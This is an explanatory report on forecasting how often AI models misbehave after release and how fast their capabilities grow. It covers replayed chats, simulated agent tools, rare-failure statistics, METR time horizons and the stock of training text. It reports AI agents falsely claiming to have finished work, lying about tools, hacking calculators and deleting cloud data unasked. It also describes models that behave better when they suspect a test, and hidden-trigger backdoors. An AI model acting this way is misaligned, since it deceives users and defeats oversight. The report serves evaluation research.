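Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations. Researchers elsewhere can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to test how well the public data could replace OpenAI's private data.

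Forecasts from the public conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is good for conversations that were two or three years old and written for much weaker models. The public conversations were less useful for comparing models. Forecasts from them correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

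Using all million conversations would have reduced the sampling error but not the mismatch with current use. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 current conversations but in only 10 of every 100,000 from 2023, because people used chatbots differently then. A million of the 2023 conversations would usually give an estimate between 8 and 12 per 100,000, well below the current rate. A sample of 100,000 current conversations would usually give an estimate between 11 and 29, which is a wider range but is centred on the current rate.

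Sheahan and Carroll ran a broader version of the test, with five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. The real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so this is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at close to its real rate, although no model behaved that way when people wrote those conversations.

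The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours involving tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6× for eight forms of dishonesty, because those eight include all six of these behaviours. A few ratios with almost no cases on one side may have inflated the raw average. Larger errors for these behaviours are still plausible, because WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

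Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The graders use it to tell deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes. Hiding it from them raised the average error for the dishonest behaviours from 3.6× to 4.0× and made the forecasts for concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Unlike private logs, public conversations are available for anyone to replay with any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those models, the ranking by flagged replies was almost identical to the ranking by Petri score (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether this is because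 ordinary chats carry information about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. The ranking also doesn't show how often a model will misbehave after release, and outsiders have no private logs to check an estimate of that rate.

They suggest that AI companies test public collections of conversations against their own logs and publish the results, as OpenAI did here. WildChat came from people using OpenAI's models, so it may forecast those models' behaviour better than that of others. Until other companies run the same test, an outside evaluator can't tell how far to trust a WildChat forecast for a model by Google or Anthropic.

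### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A chatbot's next reply is easy to regenerate because it depends mostly on the text before it. A coding agent's work is harder to regenerate because the agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

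OpenAI therefore has a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. Williams and colleagues gave it four kinds of help:

- the original task, including the real responses to the old model's commands;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely;
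- a searchable collection of real commands and responses from other tasks;
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers asked another model, the judge, to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would mistake it for the real one half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help. These tests used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge, so the final score might be lower on tasks or models not used in the tuning.

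Later scores were lower, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with a newer model as the judge. If the judge always picks correctly when it notices a flaw and guesses otherwise, a score of 42.6% means it noticed a flaw in about 15% of the pairs.

A convincing simulation could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the rates must be checked separately. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 gave rates close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, by taking actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, though OpenAI gave no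 error figure for the match.

Serious misbehaviour by agents is rare enough that sampling error matters again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as serious and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. By the formula for combining two counts, the effective number of cases is only 23, so the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%. The sample is large enough to show that Astra did better in the simulation, but too small to show whether it misbehaves a third less or two thirds less.

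### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users, which would make the forecast too low. Conventional safety tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of replayed ones, so it could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones.

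They also searched the model's chain of thought for remarks that it was being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. It seems odd that the rate was lower in simulated conversations than in real ones. One reply in a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggested that models suspect a test when they encounter tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that changed since the model last read it, which also occur in real use.

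The gap was wider for Astra, whose reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several different models had carried out. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

How much this distorts a forecast depends on which tasks make the model suspect a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of tasks and behaves perfectly in those, but would otherwise have misbehaved in them as often as in other tasks, the forecast is only about 10% too low. But suspicion and misbehaviour may have the same trigger. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, and these failures also make a model suspect a test. If half of all serious misbehaviour would normally occur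 in the suspicious 10% of tasks, the forecast would be too low by half.

Excluding the tasks in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve this, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The AI news publication Transformer noted that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may suspect tests more often than the recorded rate shows. In its own staged tests, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% to 51% of Astra's replies, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

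## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

If a developer checks n random replies and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of containing a failure. A sample of 200,000 replies with no failures, about the size of OpenAI's deployment simulations for each release, rules out only rates above 1.5 per 100,000.

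ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). If it failed on 1.5 of every 100,000 messages, it would fail about 37,500 times a day. To show by ordinary testing that failures happen less than once a day, a developer would need 7.5 billion replies without a failure, which is about three days of ChatGPT's traffic.

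Researchers try to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing either by extrapolating from the tests that came closest to failing, or by making failures more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

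Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, estimate this probability, p, for each query in a small test and use only the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They turn each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line:

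ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here one query in n scores ψ or higher, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

In a made-up test of 1,000 queries, let the riskiest query have a failure probability of 10^−4 and the tenth riskiest 10^−6. One query in 100 then reaches 10^−6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4, so ten times more queries cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a line through these two points, every further tenfold increase cuts it by another third:

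| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

If users send 100,000 such queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%, because queries slightly less risky than the worst one also contribute. The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the riskiest one were about three times less likely to cause a failure, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would be almost six times lower.

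### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 automatically written queries for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, extrapolating at most 900-fold. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The better-known figure of 86% covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

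The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. These are errors in very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel method's average error almost fivefold.

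In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one exact sentence, whose probability can be calculated without sampling any replies. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies and counted any that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5, while assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst one in the test was off by a factor of 3. Nobody has checked the method at the scale of a real service. Forecasting failures in ChatGPT's daily traffic from a test of 1,000 queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million.

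The line also assumes that the worst queries after release fail for the same reason as the worst ones in the test. If one query in 50,000 contained an odd bit of formatting that always made the model fail, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of missing it. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would then still be 1.7%, even though about two of them would be certain to fail.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) instead extrapolates from blends of the model with an unsafe model that fails more often. If 10% of replies fail when the unsafe model makes up 60% of the blend, and 1% fail when it makes up 40%, extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale to 0% gives a failure rate of 0.01% for the original model. The researchers warn that this straight-line relationship is an empirical observation and may not hold elsewhere.

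### Making failures common, then correcting

Importance sampling doesn't need a straight line. The researcher samples replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight that undoes the alteration:

failure rate ≈ average of (p/q) × f

For each sampled reply, p is now the probability that the original model would have written it, and q is the probability that the altered copy would have. f is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

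Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 replies and the altered copy fails once in ten. If the alteration makes every kind of failure 10,000 times more likely, each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered copy should contain about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000, for the original model. Finding as many failures by sampling the original model would take about 10 million replies.

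Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to get the same results, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried the approach on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For a group of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute for training the altered copies. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 16.

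The researchers measured these large gains on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, for events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They also tested a model with 2.6 billion parameters, which is still very small by current standards.

Importance sampling is unreliable when the altered copy misses one of the ways to fail, a problem that Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. In the example above, suppose half of the original failures come from a second cause that the alteration doesn't affect. A sample of 1,000 replies will usually contain none of these failures, so the estimate will be half the true rate. About one sample in 200 will contain one, which has a weight of about 1, so it adds 1/1,000 to the estimate and makes it 100 times too high. The method is right on average over many samples, but a developer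 who runs it once will probably get an answer that is too low and see no sign of a problem.

Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of an altered copy. Their method pauses the model partway through its replies, duplicates the partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the others. It splits each reply's weight among its duplicates, so the estimate stays right on average. In one test with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The reference rate came from only 13 failures in about a million plain samples, so it is too imprecise to confirm the errors of 1% to 4% that they report for the best versions of their method.

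The method's main advantage is that its estimates can stay accurate when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling, two importance-sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples concentrated on failures that fit the original definition. The best versions of the new method were off by 1% to 2%.

### Choosing which conversations to check

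A developer with millions of recorded conversations can use stratified sampling to find more failures without changing the model. The developer divides the conversations into groups, checks more of those in the riskier groups, and then weights each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations.

For instance, a filter that takes little compute might mark 1% of conversations as suspicious. If 1% of the marked conversations contain a failure, compared with one in 100,000 of the others, the overall rate is about 11 per 100,000, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one case. If the developer instead checks 5,000 from each group, it should find about 50 cases among the marked conversations and probably none among the others. Its estimate of the overall rate would then be 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0, or 10 per 100,000, close to the true rate.

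But the 3/n limit still applies to the unmarked group. Zero cases in 5,000 rules out only rates above 60 per 100,000, so the developer can't be sure that the overall rate is below about 70 per 100,000. Stratified sampling can precisely measure the rate of failures that the filter catches, but it gives a much less precise estimate for those the filter misses.

The filter also has to predict failures well. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used people's reactions to find misbehaviour, and found it about twice as often in conversations where the user's mood worsened. That can help to discover new problems, but it hardly helps to measure how often they occur. Even with the best possible split between the two groups, a sign that only doubles the risk reduces the number of conversations needed by at most about 3%.

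OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively; 2026) is a more elaborate filter that combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick the most useful data for safety evaluations. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, into a probability.

A set chosen this way contains a higher share of failures than ordinary traffic, so its raw failure rate is too high to use as a forecast. To get a forecast, a developer has to record each conversation's chance of selection and weight the conversation by the inverse of that chance. A failure with a 1% chance of selection then counts 100 times as much as one the filter was certain to select. Some of the sample should always be random, because weighting can't account for conversations that had no chance of selection.

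### When the rare thing is the input

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, studied failures that depend on an unusual input rather than on chance in how the model picks its reply. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a very small model produce a particular token. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the particular tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked its estimates against about 4.3 billion runs.

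Researchers tried two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. The first, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that favour the token. The second works even if no sampled input produces the token. It records the model's internal state just before the model chooses a token, splits each recorded state into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. Any first part can then go with any second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. The estimate is the share of those combinations that would produce the token.

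Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input, so it would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the output as random would give the right probability straight away.

In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombining method tended to overestimate because the two parts aren't independent. Their own method estimates the rare event's probability in stages. If one in ten internal states reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth stage is one in a million.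 The researcher only has to estimate probabilities of about 10%.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombining one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The recombining method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it erred toward overestimating. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might therefore prefer it.

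### False alarms, new users and hidden triggers

When failures are very rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If one reply in a million is a failure and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, a million replies will produce about 100 false alarms and one real case. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help, because the actual number varies by about ten from sample to sample.

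Importance sampling can make this worse. An ordinary reply is about as likely under the altered copy as under the original, so its weight is close to 1. In the earlier example, where real failures had a weight of 1/10,000, one false alarm among 1,000 replies would make the estimate about 100 times too high. Someone therefore has to hand-check the flagged replies with the largest weights.

A forecast also depends on who will use the model. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the rate of safety violations for a population in which a chosen fraction of users is hostile. If ordinary users cause one violation in 10 million messages and hostile users one in 1,000, the overall rate is 2 in 10 million when one user in 10,000 is hostile, and about 50 times that when one in 100 is. The developer couldn't learn which fraction to expect by running more test queries of either kind. Angell and colleagues found that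 even harmless rewording can change a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

New kinds of work can bring failures that no earlier sample contains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

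Failures are even harder to forecast in a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, because extrapolation and reweighting both start from how the model behaves in tests. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter after release. Importance sampling would still have to find the trigger, so Hilton considers methods that examine the model's internal workings more promising. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, such methods were less accurate than importance sampling, and the largest model had only four layers.

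## How reliable are trends drawn through past models?

Forecasters who extend a trend through past models can't run experiments to get more data points, because each point is a leading model already released, with its release date. By contrast, a researcher who doubts a scaling law can train another small model, and one who doubts a failure rate can sample more replies. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* counts only 26 models in METR's results file up to April 2026, but forecasters can extend a trend line years ahead, to models that nobody has designed yet.

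### From task times to a trend line

To calculate time horizons, METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for one hour and four hours, this is two hours). These people are as new to the work as a freelancer would be, so METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. If all the times were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would still be right, but if the factor were larger for longer tasks, the trend would look steeper than it is.

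METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%.

METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.41, so the model should complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. On such a flat curve, small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. If the model had completed 60% of the five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same β, its horizon would have been twice as long.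 METR's upper limit for this model was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

The trend is a straight line through the logarithms of the leading models' horizons:

log₂(horizon) = a + release date/T

METR's original 2025 study drew its trend line through the time horizons of 12 models, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The horizons began at two seconds, for GPT-2 in 2019. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, but an exponential trend fitted much better.

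METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times estimated with the original tasks and with the enlarged suite. For models since 2019, the estimate hardly changed, going from 196 days (interval 162 to 223) with the original tasks to 197 with the enlarged suite. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131. The choice of tasks therefore matters more for the recent trend, which is the one forecasters want to extend.

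### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't need human task times. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, which works because those scores largely rise and fall together. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

An old model and a new one can be placed on this scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as capable. Forecasters can still compare how many points the leading models gain per year, provided that a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

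Forecasters can also use the index to estimate time horizons indirectly. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

### Two years on

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of five hours, and a forecaster wants to predict the best model's horizon in two years. METR's figures support several doubling times. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives a shorter one than any of these, about 3.5 months, based on models from 2024 and 2025.

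| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 days | Since 2019, original tasks, upper limit | 10× | 48 hours |
| 196 days | Since 2019, original tasks, central estimate | 13× | 66 hours |
| 162 days | Since 2019, original tasks, lower limit | 23× | 114 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, enlarged suite | 48× | 240 hours |
| 3.5 months | Models from 2024 and 2025 | 116× | 580 hours |

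The forecasts range from just over one 40-hour week of work to more than 14. Both faster rates are outside the interval for the trend since 2019. That interval measures how well the data determine a single straight line and doesn't allow for a change in its slope.

### Noise or a change in the trend?

A new model well above the line may be there by luck, or it may be the first point on a steeper line. Suppose the doubling time suddenly drops from seven months to 3.5. New models would be at 1.35 times the old line's value after three months, 2 times after seven months, and 4 times after 14 months. The uncertainty about a single model can be larger than any of these gaps, so a real change can go undetected for a year.

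Retesting old models would measure the earlier trend more precisely, but measuring the trend after a change requires new models, and forecasters have to wait for companies to release them. METR's original study suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based that estimate on six data points. Later models supported the estimate, and growth in the Epoch index also sped up in 2024.

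*Over eight months of progress in two* examines the jump on the Epoch index made by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. One possible cause is a larger training run, but an outside guess of the model's training compute, 10^27 FLOP, is roughly what the long-term trend would predict. If a single large run caused the jump, progress might return to the old slope from a higher level, whereas a lasting increase in the speed of Anthropic's research would keep the slope steeper. One data point is not enough to tell which of these happened.

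A total can also grow at an increasing rate even if each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rises as Anthropic's share increases. A line through the best model of each period can get steeper for a similar reason, when a company that was improving faster all along takes the lead.

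### When models outgrow the tasks

METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Passing or failing one of them therefore changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points, and on a curve like Opus 4.5's, a change of ten points is enough to double the horizon.

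Running the same five tasks more often would do little to reduce the uncertainty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks are in the suite, and METR needs new long tasks to reduce it. These are slow to make, because timing three people on one 40-hour task takes three working weeks of expert labour.

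As of May 2026, METR had not yet published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Forecasters can fill such gaps with the five-point rule, as Todd did when he used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the best models had horizons of 30 to 40 hours. But this method assumes that the rule, which comes from weaker models, still holds at horizons so long that METR has almost no tasks to check it.

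### How earlier forecasts have fared

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about two hours in April 2025. If horizons doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have reached 6.6 hours. If they doubled every 3.5 months, it would have reached 22 hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview includes 22 hours but not 6.6. Forecasting from one model is a rough test, since o3 may have been above or below the trend, but the seven-month forecast was probably too low.

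People who follow these trends closely also guessed too low. In early 2026, a METR researcher already thought forecasts they had made a month before were much too conservative. The researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was close to that by May.

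Naam argues that the forecasts were far too high for real work. Figures from inside the companies suggest that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the Epoch index gives task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that predicted very fast progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

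Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR's testers may take up to ten times longer than an expert who knows the work, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Staff also choose which tasks to give a model, and if they assign harder ones as models improve, the internal figures will understate progress. Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score can be wrong about what that score means for a job. For example, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

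### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in October 2025 would have expected the index to reach its October 2026 level about 11 months later than it did.

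METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's doubts. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

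In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no statistically significant acceleration in its own index, which is built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. About six months of data was too little to distinguish a modest acceleration from none, so the result is weak evidence that the rate was steady. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

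The two reports can both be right, because they cover different companies, use different tests and divide the past at different dates. Google DeepMind's position also shifted within weeks. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the lab's faster progress to AI that helps develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

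### What outsiders can't see

METR's estimate included three models that Anthropic hadn't released, which had finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi discusses their effect on the trend in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI developing its own successors). With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to believe, and it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders would have had to wait for the models' release to see this.

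Anthropic's public documents didn't make up for the missing data. METR concluded that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that outsiders couldn't examine.

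METR's full assessment ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other companies speed up too.

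Forecasters need to know what caused the acceleration to decide how far to extend the new line. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research, with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. If METR is right, better models could speed up research further, and even the steeper line would be too low. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, in which case progress should slow when budgets stop growing so fast.

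## How much human text is there, and who can use it?

The supply of training text, like money, may stop growing so fast. Each generation of language models has trained on more text than the last, while people's output of new text grows slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper revised in 2024, is the best-known forecast of when developers will reach the end of the public supply. The revised forecast is that a single training run will need all the usable public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

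Training doesn't use text up, so any number of companies can train on the same web page, year after year. But once a model has trained on all the text there is, its developer can't give the next model a larger training set by collecting more.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Nobody can count the text on the web directly. Villalobos and colleagues began with the number of pages in Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion. They took the average length of a page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most public training sets draw on. It comes to about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

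250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Each of these inputs is uncertain, so the estimate comes from a simulation that drew every input from a range of plausible values. The simulation gave a raw stock of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

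Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock of text from the number of people online. They put uploads by internet users at between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in all years combined. That total includes posts and messages that search engines can't reach, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit for the public web.

The raw stock needs two adjustments. Much of the web is too poor to be worth training on, and the study puts the usable share between 10% and 40%. The lower figure comes from an experiment in which a model did best after the researchers had thrown away 90% of the raw text. The other adjustment goes the opposite way. A model still learns something when it reads the same text again, and Epoch AI counts this as making the stock two to five times larger. With values near the middle of both ranges, the sum is:

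510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

People usually quote this figure, which has a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It measures effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would help as much as the real text plus its repeats. The same calculation implies only about 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text.

The usable share depends on how well developers can find decent text among the bad. They have been getting better at this, so pages they would have discarded in 2024 may now be used for training. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open model, describes a classifier trained to pick out pages with rare factual knowledge from text that ordinary filters rate as medium to low quality.

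The first version of the forecast underestimated the supply of high-quality text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that good training text was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Because curated material is scarce, they estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would be using all of it by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than the curated collections. That finding raised the estimate fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it again.

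### How fast training sets grow

Villalobos and colleagues made two projections of demand for training data and gave them equal weight. One extends the historical trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3. The largest sets in 2024 were typically around 10 trillion tokens.

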